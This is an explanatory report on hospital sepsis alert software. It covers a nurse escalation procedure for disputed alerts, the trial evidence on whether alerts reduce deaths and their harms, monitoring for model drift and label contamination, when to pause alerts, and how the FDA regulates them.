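Northern Light Health's workflow *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs ward nurses who receive an alert to notify the provider for direction and document the notification. This is consistent with *Tips for a hospital sepsis prevention program* (Johnson and Crumlett, 2021), which describes screening as checking for findings the nurse should report, not diagnosing sepsis. But the workflow doesn't cover what to do if the provider fails to answer or the charge nurse insists on following the protocol. The procedure below covers both, using the woman in Nevada as the example. Its time limits are illustrative.

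1. **Examine the patient.** The nurse checks her blood pressure, breathing and mental state, and looks for reasons for caution, such as a dialysis catheter or swollen legs.
2. **Hold only the task that looks dangerous.** The nurse holds the fluid but still places an intravenous line and draws the lactate and blood cultures. She needs nobody's permission to do this, and a charge nurse cannot order her to start the fluid until a provider has decided.
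3. **Call the provider at once.** The nurse reports the low blood pressure, the sepsis flag, the catheter and the task she is holding. Because the patient may be in shock, she calls the rapid-response team if no provider arrives within five minutes.
4. **Let the provider decide at the bedside.** The provider may order the full dose, a smaller one, a drug that raises blood pressure, or a combination. If the order is for less than 30 mL/kg, the provider records the volume and the reason, as SEP-1 requires.
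5. **Settle any remaining disagreement quickly.** If the nurse still thinks the order is unsafe, she asks for a second physician or the rapid-response team. She may decline to give the treatment herself, but she does not replace it with her own choice, and the provider can give it or ask someone else to.
6. **Set the next check.** The nurse and provider agree to look again in 15 minutes. The override applies to one task at one moment, so a further fall in blood pressure reopens the decision.
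7. **Write one note.** It covers the alert, the task held, the finding, the call, the decision and the next check. The same entry should close the alert and supply the data for later review. E.C. Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse in Modesto, told Hwang that a false alert could take him close to an hour, partly because he and the physician both had to write a report.
8. **Review the decision without assuming that the nurse was wrong.** A small group of nurses and physicians reads a sample of overrides each month, along with a sample of cases in which staff followed the alert. The hospital treats a careless override like any other careless decision. If dialysis keeps appearing as the reason, it changes the protocol so that a dialysis patient's alert calls a physician before anyone hangs the fluid.

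## Judging whether alerts improve patient outcomes

Deaths may not fall even when a sepsis score is accurate and staff respond to it sensibly. For an alert to help, clinicians must learn something new from it and act in time, and the earlier treatment must improve the patient's outcome. The benefit must also outweigh any harm to patients the software flags by mistake.

The benefit of alerts can shrink at each step. For example, in a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 sepsis patients, 100 would die without an alert.

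1. The software flags 600 of the 1,000.
2. Clinicians are already treating half of those, which leaves 300.
3. Staff respond in time to half of the 300, so 150 patients get treatment sooner.
4. Fifteen of the 150 would have died, and earlier treatment saves one in five of them.

The alert reduces deaths from 100 to 97. A trial would need about 155,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One study of a sepsis alert reports a 17% fall in deaths, which would be far harder to achieve. Even if clinicians had suspected sepsis in none of the 600 flagged patients and responded to every alert, earlier treatment would have to prevent 28% of the deaths among those patients.

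Clinicians often already know that a patient may have sepsis when an alert appears. A night nurse who frequently reports new sepsis alerts to the residents wrote, in a comment on an article in the doctors' newsletter Sensible Medicine, that "in most cases we are already doing what we would anyway". The benefit of earlier treatment is also uncertain, because the two randomised trials of faster antibiotics did not show a clear fall in deaths.

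Few researchers have measured whether sepsis alerts improve patient outcomes. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency departments, and only three measured outcomes in real patients.

### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, tested an alert that did not use machine learning. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran the trial on the wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and published it in JAMA in 2025. Critical Care Reviews describes the results in detail.

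The alert, described in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), used qSOFA. Prescott and colleagues advise against using this three-item score as a hospital's only screening tool. The software gave one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, and any reduction in alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered the alert. The nurse then received a message to notify the medical team, the charge nurse's handheld device sounded, and the physician had to record whether the patient had sepsis.

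Staff on these wards also received training, a live display of their response times and a report every two weeks, so SCREEN tested the alert together with efforts to get staff to respond to it.

The researchers used a *stepped-wedge* design. At first, the software generated alerts on all 45 wards but hid them from staff. About every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, began showing the alerts, until all 45 did. This let the researchers compare patients whose alerts staff could see with similar patients whose alerts were hidden.

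After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,055 patients. On wards with visible alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with silent alerts. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

### How both results can be true

In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with the alert are enrolled later than most patients without it. The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through SCREEN, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. A larger share of the visible-alert group also had weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%).

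The example below uses similar proportions of COVID-19 patients, but the death rates are invented. The alert reduces the risk of death by 15% in both kinds of patient.

| | Silent alert | Visible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without COVID-19 | 9,500, of whom 247 die (2.6%) | 8,800, of whom 194 die (2.2%) |
| Patients with COVID-19 | 500, of whom 60 die (12.0%) | 1,200, of whom 122 die (10.2%) |
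| All patients | 10,000, of whom 307 die (3.1%) | 10,000, of whom 316 die (3.2%) |

Each kind of patient does better with the alert, but the alert group's overall results look slightly worse because it contains more high-risk patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Analysts adjust for risk to try to recover the 15% by comparing patients at similar risk.

The crude comparison is therefore the wrong one to use, but the adjusted result can still be biased if the adjustment is incomplete. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, planned to account for the hospital and for whether a ward was treating COVID-19 patients, and to treat other differences between wards and time periods as random variation. This may not fully remove a steady trend over time. Treatment for COVID-19 improved from mid-2020, when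 doctors began to use steroids. If more patients with COVID-19 were surviving by the time most wards had the alert, the analysis could attribute some of that improvement to the alert.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by what staff did after an alert. In the hospitals' records from the year before the trial, 18.3% of ward patients met the alert criteria. Of these patients, 8.16% died, which accounted for nearly half of all deaths. If the alert could help only patients who met the criteria, it would have to prevent about 2.6 deaths per 100 of them to reduce total deaths by 15%.

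In the trial, visible alerts changed early care only modestly. Within 12 hours of the alert, 14.4% of patients received intravenous fluids when it was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. For lactate tests, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. The summary *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports no significant rise in antibiotic orders in that time. Giving fluids to about eight more patients in every 100 seems unlikely to save two or three of them.

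Deaths also fell among patients with no documented infection. The alert may have brought doctors to patients with other emergencies, as Banner's automatic lactate tests did. Something unrelated to the alert could also have been improving outcomes for all patients. SCREEN is good evidence that visible alerts did not raise the death rate and may have lowered it, but the true reduction is probably smaller than 15%.

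### The harms in SCREEN

Several complications became more common when staff could see the alerts. The last column of the table below applies each adjusted result to the rate in the silent group to put benefits and harms on the same scale.

| Outcome | Silent | Visible | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) | Change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) | About 5 fewer |
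| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) | About 4 fewer |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) | About 2 fewer |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) | About 7 more |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) | 1 or 2 more |
| *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) | 1 or 2 more |

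The rise in dialysis is the most worrying result. Some patients whom the alert saved may have lived long enough to need dialysis, but even if every one of them had, that would explain only about five of the seven extra cases. Antibiotics and COVID-19 can both damage the kidneys. Any doubt the pandemic raises about the fall in deaths applies equally to the rise in dialysis.

The increase in *C. difficile* would be expected if the alerts led to more antibiotic use, and Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked a sepsis alert to increases in both. In SCREEN, 80.8% of patients with a visible alert received a new antibiotic during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of those with a silent alert. But across all patients, the average number of days without antibiotics was almost the same in the two groups. The extra code blue calls may mean that staff called for help more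 readily, rather than that more patients had cardiac arrests.

Adam Cifu, a physician, argued in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* that the trial should not change hospital practice. He called the benefit "minuscule" and attributed the harms to overtreatment. He also objected that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

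Crude deaths were slightly higher with the alert, although Cifu based his estimate of its benefit on a crude fall of 0.1 percentage points, or one life per 1,000 patients. Readers who defended the trial were right that the adjusted figure is the relevant one. They put it at about one life saved for every 200 patients admitted, with or without sepsis, which would be a large benefit from a pop-up message. Cifu's point about deaths after discharge still stands, because a hospital needs to know whether patients survived, including after they left.

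### Seven smaller trials combined

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled the seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts in adults found in a search up to June 2024, before SCREEN was published. The trials included 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of death to an 18% increase, including no effect.

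In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, the average was only 0.08 hours (about five minutes) shorter with an alert, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hospital stays were about a quarter of a day shorter, which could also be due to chance. If an alert barely speeds up treatment, there is little reason to expect it to save many lives.

Ein Alshaeba and colleagues conclude that the trials do not justify recommending screening and that guidelines should reconsider their recommendation. Prescott and colleagues nevertheless kept it in 2026. The pooled estimate is almost identical to SCREEN's adjusted result but only weakly supports that result, because the smaller trials are too imprecise to distinguish a 15% reduction from no reduction.

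### Randomised trials of machine-learning alerts

In 2019, MetroHealth in Cleveland tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in its emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that researchers led by Yasir Tarabichi randomly assigned individual patients to two groups. Staff received the alerts for 285 patients with sepsis, while for another 313 the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

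Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, according to Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5).

This trial is the best randomised evidence that a commercial sepsis score can help patients, even though version 1 of the score ranked patients' risk poorly at other hospitals. But the software also notified a pharmacist, whose work getting the drug to the bedside could account for much of the 42 minutes saved. The trial took place in one emergency department and was too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths.

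*Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, by Kijpaisalratana, Saoraya and colleagues, reports a trial that compared a machine-learning alert with the usual alert process in a Thai emergency department. Al-Juhani and colleagues note that 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% in the comparison group. Most patients were already getting prompt treatment without the new alert, so it had less room to help. Taj and colleagues list a reduction in deaths for four studies, which include neither this trial nor MetroHealth's.

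Boussina and colleagues note that a much smaller American trial, which randomised 142 intensive care patients, did find fewer deaths and shorter stays with a machine-learning alert than with a simpler electronic alert. According to Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, average stays fell from 13.0 to 10.3 days and the death rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, a difference of roughly nine deaths between groups of about 70 patients. Two earlier intensive care trials of rule-based alerts, each with more than 400 patients, found no difference in deaths, so the small trial probably overstates the benefit. A Swedish trial by Sjövall and Persson (2022), described in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, randomised 305 patients, but mainly to test the algorithm's accuracy.

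### Reminders and feedback after someone suspects sepsis

Software can also help after a clinician has recognised possible sepsis. Leisman and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, tested a system that paged staff when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing the three-hour bundle. Of 1,377 such patients, 670 were in the group whose clinicians received pages.

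The pages worked as reminders, since 22.7% of patients in the paging group received the complete bundle, compared with 17.1% of the others. Death rates were similar, at 8.4% and 8.3%. About two-thirds of patients in both groups had cultures that grew nothing, which suggests that many may not have had a bacterial infection for the bundle to treat. The trial could not rule out a modest effect on deaths, but it shows that a hospital can improve its bundle results by a quarter or more without visibly changing survival.

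*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of feedback given after treatment to 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model read patients' charts at discharge and judged whether their care had met SEP-1. One group of physicians received the usual feedback, while the other received the model's findings about their own cases soon after discharge.

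SEP-1 compliance was 82.9% among physicians who received the rapid feedback and 70.1% among the others. Most of the gap came from the requirement to give 30 mL/kg of fluid, which 13.2% of cases failed without rapid feedback and 1.7% failed with it. The researchers describe this item as sensitive to documentation, so physicians may have learned to record why they gave less fluid without changing how much they gave. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but 301 patients were too few to rule out a difference.

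That kind of feedback may be useful when Medicare payments depend on SEP-1, but a hospital should not report a rise in compliance as evidence that more patients are surviving.

### TREWS: comparing prompt and slow responses

The best-known claims that machine learning reduces sepsis deaths come from non-randomised studies. Adams and colleagues published the main one, on TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert that clinicians responded to so often. Taj and colleagues report that the study monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis. Patients' adjusted risk of death was 18.7% lower (in relative terms) when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when no provider confirmed it in that time.

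Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast confirmation by a provider with slow or absent confirmation, not hospitals with TREWS and hospitals without it. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also differ from the rest.

Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, with a fever and a clear source of infection, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have sepsis and a confusing second illness, and 20% of them die. In this example, confirming the alert does not affect anyone's survival.

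| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 800, of whom 80 die | 200, of whom 20 die |
| Confusing cases | 500, of whom 100 die | 500, of whom 100 die |
| All cases | 1,300, of whom 180 die (13.8%) | 700, of whom 120 die (17.1%) |

The death rate is 19% lower in the confirmed group, although confirmation had no effect on deaths. Doctors recognised the obvious cases faster, and those patients were already less likely to die.

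Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, which removes some of this bias. It is harder to adjust for how confusing a case looked, because that is rarely recorded as a number. When Rhee and colleagues made this adjustment by reading charts, the apparent link between SEP-1 compliance and survival was no longer clear.

The TREWS result may still reflect a real benefit. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly got their first antibiotic order sooner, and the study could understate the benefit if doctors confirmed the sickest patients first. But the 18.7% reduction is an estimate for patients whose doctors respond promptly, so a hospital cannot expect it just from installing the software.

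### COMPOSER: before and after

Boussina and colleagues compared sepsis deaths in two San Diego emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive COMPOSER's alerts. The share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital fell from 10.3% (of 5,065) before the launch to 9.5% (of 1,152) in the five months after it, a relative fall of about 8%.

The published 17% relative reduction in mortality compares the observed rate of 9.5% with COMPOSER to an estimated 11.4% without it (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The researchers estimated the second rate with a statistical model of earlier trends, seasons and patients' characteristics. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 extra survivors, whereas a simple comparison with the earlier rate of 10.3% would give about nine. More than half of the claimed benefit therefore depends on the model's prediction that deaths would have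 risen without COMPOSER.

Live alerts can also add mildly ill patients to the sepsis count, because the cultures and antibiotics that doctors order in response help those patients meet the definition. The death rate among sepsis patients then falls even if the alerts save no lives.

The two departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards, an 11% increase. The example below assumes that all the additional cases were mild.

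| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that would have counted as sepsis anyway | 1,000, of whom 103 die | 1,000, of whom 103 die |
| Additional mild cases | None | 106, of whom 3 die |
| Death rate among all cases | 10.3% | 9.6% |

That would be enough to produce almost all of the observed fall. It is probably not the full explanation, because patients' organ-failure scores and ventilator use were similar in the two periods, and the later period ran through winter, when infections are more common. But a study that counts only patients with a sepsis label cannot rule it out.

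The changes in treatment were also small for such a large effect on survival. After the launch, 84.6% of patients received antibiotics on time, compared with an expected 82.8%. That is about two more patients in every 100, and the analysis implies that about two more in every 100 survived. Among patients who qualified for fluids, the share who received them on time rose by about five percentage points, which may have helped.

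The death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* that patients at the other, a specialist centre, may have had illnesses that even prompt treatment could not overcome. They also point out that staff knew they were being observed and might respond less diligently later. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patients who received an alert but did not have sepsis, so the study cannot show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

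### Comparisons between hospitals and phases

A before-and-after study is more convincing if some hospitals are not yet using the alert, because their results show what was changing anyway. Kaiser Permanente introduced its general deterioration alert at 19 hospitals in stages. Taj and colleagues report that, among patients who reached the alert's threshold, the adjusted risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals using the alert than at those not yet using it (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). That is about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. Remote nurses reviewed every score before calling the ward, so the result applies to the nurses and the software together. The analysis also avoids the problem of the sepsis label, because it selected patients by their score.

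Honeyford and colleagues (2020) studied a digital sepsis alert that a group of London hospitals switched on in phases. As in SCREEN, the alert ran silently before staff could see it. Among 21,183 patients, the odds of death within 30 days were 24% lower when the alert was visible (odds ratio 0.76, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.84). Patients who needed antibiotics were also more likely to receive them within an hour. Comparing visible alerts with silent ones is a strength of the study, but the phases were not randomized, so other improvements in sepsis care could have contributed to these results.

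Pooling studies of this kind produces more impressive results without removing their biases. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pools 36 studies, only six of them randomised. It uses the results of the other 30 as its starting assumption, then updates it with the trials. The estimated risk of death is 29% lower with an alert, and 44% lower when the alert uses machine learning. A 44% reduction would be remarkable for a new drug, and it is hardly credible for software that misses many cases and often flags patients whom doctors are already treating. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* has a similar weakness, since only one of its 22 studies is a randomised trial.

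Taj and colleagues decided not to pool the TREWS and COMPOSER studies. The TREWS study compares clinicians' responses to an alert, and the COMPOSER study compares actual deaths with predicted deaths, so averaging their results would not answer either study's question.

### A trial that could separate the score from the response

Most of these programmes introduced other changes along with the alert. SCREEN added training and feedback, MetroHealth added a pharmacist, and Kaiser added remote nurses. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* (Arabi, Al-Dorzi and colleagues, 2017) studied a programme that combined an alert with a sepsis response team. If patients do better after such a change, the hospital cannot tell whether it should pay for the software, the people or both.

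A *factorial* trial can separate the effect of the score from that of the team. It randomly assigns hospitals or wards to have neither, the score alone, the team alone, or both. Where staff don't have the score, the software still runs but doesn't show them its output. In the team-only group, a worried nurse or doctor can still call the team. The results might look like this invented example.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Score hidden | Score visible |
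|---|---|---|
| Usual response | 30 | 29 |
| Response team and treatment protocol | 27 | 24 |

Here the score alone prevents one death per 1,000 patients and the team alone prevents three. Together they prevent six, so the score is more useful when a team is ready to act on it. If the bottom row were 27 and 27, the score would add no benefit to the team's work, and the hospital should keep the team and stop paying for the score. Adding a group that uses a simple rule, such as NEWS, would show whether machine learning improves on a score that nurses can work out by hand.

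The details of the design should deal with the weaknesses of the earlier studies:

- All four arrangements run at the same time until the end, so that a pandemic or a new treatment affects them equally.
- The analysis includes every patient admitted, not only those with a sepsis label.
- Researchers count deaths within 90 days wherever they happen.
- They also count dialysis, *C. difficile* and antibiotics given to patients without sepsis, along with the nursing time that the alerts take.

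The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. SCREEN's planners calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%. Testing whether the score and the team work better together takes roughly four times as many patients, assuming an effect of the same size, so several large health systems would have to take part.

At least one factorial trial in sepsis is planned. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a stepped-wedge design with two interventions and a control group. It lists a planned start in February 2026 and completion of the main results in December 2027.

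A single hospital that already has a response team can keep the team on every ward and show the score on half of them, chosen at random. Within a few months, it could learn whether showing the score leads to faster antibiotic treatment for patients with sepsis, and how many other patients receive antibiotics unnecessarily. It will have too few deaths to compare mortality.

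## Monitoring the system after launch and meeting legal duties

A sepsis score that passed its silent test can become less accurate even if the hospital doesn't change the threshold. This *drift* may result from changes in patients, charting, laboratory practice or software, and a hospital will notice it only if it keeps measuring the score's accuracy. Federal rules also affect what vendors must disclose about a score and what hospitals must check.

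### What changes after launch

A hospital's mix of patients can change within weeks in an epidemic, or over years as the hospital adds services. The University of Michigan reports that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opens a cancer ward should therefore retest the model there.

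Charting habits can change too. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's version 2 treats an empty oxygen field as room air. If staff began recording oxygen in a new field that the software does not read, it would treat patients on high-flow oxygen as if they needed none and could underestimate their risk. Monitors that file vital signs automatically could cause it to overestimate risk, because every brief jump in pulse would reach the record.

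If the laboratory reported blood counts faster, version 2 would be able to score more patients in their first hour. A new analyser might report a white-cell count as 12,000 instead of 12, and an error in converting the units would distort every score that uses the count.

A software update can change what a given score means. Michigan's threshold for version 1 was 6, but version 2 reached 60% sensitivity there at a threshold of 14. A hospital that upgraded and kept the old threshold would flag many more patients than it intended. Before an update goes live, the hospital can run the old and new software on the same patients. It should also keep a dated log of changes to the model, the record system and the laboratory's tests, so staff can check it when the alert rate jumps.

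### Epic's alerts during COVID-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's model at four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. A score of 6 triggered an alert, and they counted at most one alert per patient per day.

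| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. If the share of patients with an alert had stayed the same, there would have been about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. That helps explain why the share rose, but the total could rise only because more patients had high scores.

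The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Two weeks after the first case, total alerts had risen by 9%, but the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than 60%, so a hospital that tracked only the total might have noticed the problem late. An average across hospitals could also have hidden the problem, because the share generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied at the smaller ones.

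Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study does not prove that the model had become worse at detecting sepsis. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 that damages the organs is itself a form of sepsis. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. The researchers concluded that a hospital using such software must be able to assess its alerts quickly and switch them off.

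### Why live alerts can look more accurate than they are

Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital can no longer measure accuracy as it did in silent mode, because of a problem called *label contamination*. An alert can prompt staff to order the culture and antibiotics that count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alarm may be counted as correct.

In the invented example below, a hospital has 10,000 similar visits in each period. After the alerts go live, 80 patients receive cultures and antibiotics because of false alarms. All 80 already have organ dysfunction from another cause.

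| | Silent alerts | Live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Flagged patients who meet the definition | 240 | 320 |
| Unflagged patients who meet the definition | 160 | 160 |
| PPV | 15% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 67% |
| Share of all visits counted as sepsis | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The software is no better at finding sepsis in the second period. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would learn partly from doctors' responses to its own alerts.

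Live alerts can also make a good score look less accurate than it is. If an alert leads to prompt antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Kamran and colleagues check for label leakage by discarding scores that came after clinicians acted. This does not solve this problem, because the alert comes before the orders it prompts, so its score is kept.

The simplest partial remedy is to watch the share of visits that count as sepsis, which rises from 4.0% to 4.8% in the example. Wong and colleagues relied on this check when they tested version 2 with live alerts. But their four health systems had already been using live alerts from version 1, so the earlier sepsis rates may have been contaminated too. Their comparison of the two versions could also slightly favour version 2, because version 1 ran silently and only version 2's alerts could prompt the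 orders that made a patient count as a case.

A better remedy is for clinicians to review a random sample of charts without knowing which patients had alerts. The sample should include unflagged patients so that reviewers can find cases the model missed. Chart review is slow, and the treatment a patient received may still influence reviewers. The strongest check is to hide the alerts for some patients or wards, chosen at random, for a limited period. Some clinicians will object, although hiding alerts is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether they help.

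### What to track each month

| Measure | How to count it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patient-days | Alerts divided by the total days patients spent in hospital, times 100 | A rise: sicker patients, an update or a charting error. A sudden fall: missing data |
| PPV | Share of a random sample of flagged patients whom reviewers judge to have sepsis | A fall: drift, or less sepsis in the hospital |
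| Missed cases | Sepsis patients with no alert before treatment, including those who died or moved to intensive care | A rise: a threshold set too high, or patients the model handles badly |
| Response time | Minutes from alert to bedside assessment, and from alert to treatment | A rise: fatigue, short staffing or unclear responsibility |
| Overrides | Share of alerts and of attached tasks that staff decline, by reason | Many "already treated": late alerts. Almost none: staff may think overrides are forbidden |
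| Antibiotic use | Courses that began after an alert and ended within three days because there was no infection, plus *C. difficile* cases | A rise: overtreatment |
| Fluid harms | Patients who needed new breathing support or dialysis within 48 hours of a large fluid dose that followed an alert | Any case: read the chart |

Alert counts and PPV are easier to interpret together. If alerts rise but reviewers find the same PPV, the hospital probably has more patients with sepsis and may need more staff to respond. If alerts rise and the PPV falls, the analyst should look for drift. Staff should also break the figures down by unit and shift, since a fault on one ward may not show up in the hospital's total.

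Monthly samples are small, so many month-to-month changes in PPV will be due to chance. If reviewers read 50 flagged charts and judge that ten patients had sepsis, the measured PPV is 20%, but the true figure could be from about 9% to 31%. Pooling three months of charts narrows the range to about 14% to 26%.

### Who reviews the results

A monthly review group needs people who can explain the numbers and people who can act on them. It could include bedside nurses from the units with the most alerts, a physician, a pharmacist and an analyst who knows how data reach the model. One member should be on call with the authority to switch off the alerts the same day, because a problem such as a broken data feed cannot wait for the next meeting.

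Michigan's pause shows why nurses belong in the group. They noticed the excess alerts at the time, more than a year before the 24-hospital counts came out. Nurses may also be able to explain a strange result, for example if everyone enters vital signs at the end of a busy shift. The hospital should give them paid time for this work and tell the wards what it changed in response. Otherwise nurses have little reason to keep recording why they overrode an alert.

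### When to pause or withdraw an alert

The hospital should decide before launch what would make it pause the alerts. These are reasonable grounds for doing so the same day:

- The software receives wrong, missing or badly delayed data.
- An update has gone live without a local test.
- A patient has suffered serious harm, and the alert or its protocol may have contributed.
- The alert rate has doubled, and staff cannot keep up or explain why.

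Staff also need another way to screen patients during the pause, such as scoring NEWS by hand, because some may have come to rely on the software. The hospital must tell every shift that the alert is off, or a nurse may think the lack of an alert means a patient is fine. Sometimes the hospital doesn't need to pause the whole system. If the alert is accurate but its protocol gives too much fluid to dialysis patients, the hospital can remove the fluid order and keep the alert.

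Withdrawing a tool makes sense when repairs have failed, or when it works but gives staff no new information. UC Davis Health withdrew the BioButton for the second reason. This small sensor, worn on the chest, tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. It is not a sepsis score, but its alerts raised similar problems.

Scientific American reports that UC Davis introduced the device on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who had followed a sepsis alert against her judgement, said its alerts were vague and often led nowhere. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe pointed out that its three measurements would change late in such a stroke, after signs it did not measure, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient.

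The hospital ended the pilot after about a year. Beebe said nurses were recognising the sickest patients faster than the device did. UC Davis said it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither account includes figures, but the hospital compared the device with the care patients already had, which is also the right comparison for a sepsis score.

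### How many hospitals test their models

Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in Health Affairs (2025) and found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy with local data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. About 40% of all hospitals therefore both used a model and had tested its accuracy locally.

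The federal health-IT office later published more encouraging results from the 2024 survey. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, roughly four in five said they evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias. The two sets of results may not be comparable, because a hospital that tested only one of its models could count as having evaluated them. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers and cover all kinds of predictive model, so the evaluation rate for sepsis scores could be higher or lower.

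### When the FDA treats a sepsis alert as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
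- It offers recommendations to a clinician and does not direct the decision.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022 and revised it twice in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classifies software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. Such software fails the third or fourth condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the clinician has little time to examine the reasons for it. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it expects to be stronger when a decision is urgent.

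| Software function | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offers a clinician a choice of standard order sets | Not a device, if it also lets her review the basis |
| Predicts long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary records | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, if one answer is clinically appropriate |
| Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating | Device |
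| Detects sepsis and alerts a clinician | Device |

The 2022 guidance already treated risk scores for conditions such as sepsis as devices, as MedTech Dive reported at the time. Under that guidance, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. The FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth. The 6 January text still contained a reference to the old rule. National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight, and the FDA deleted such a reference on 29 January.

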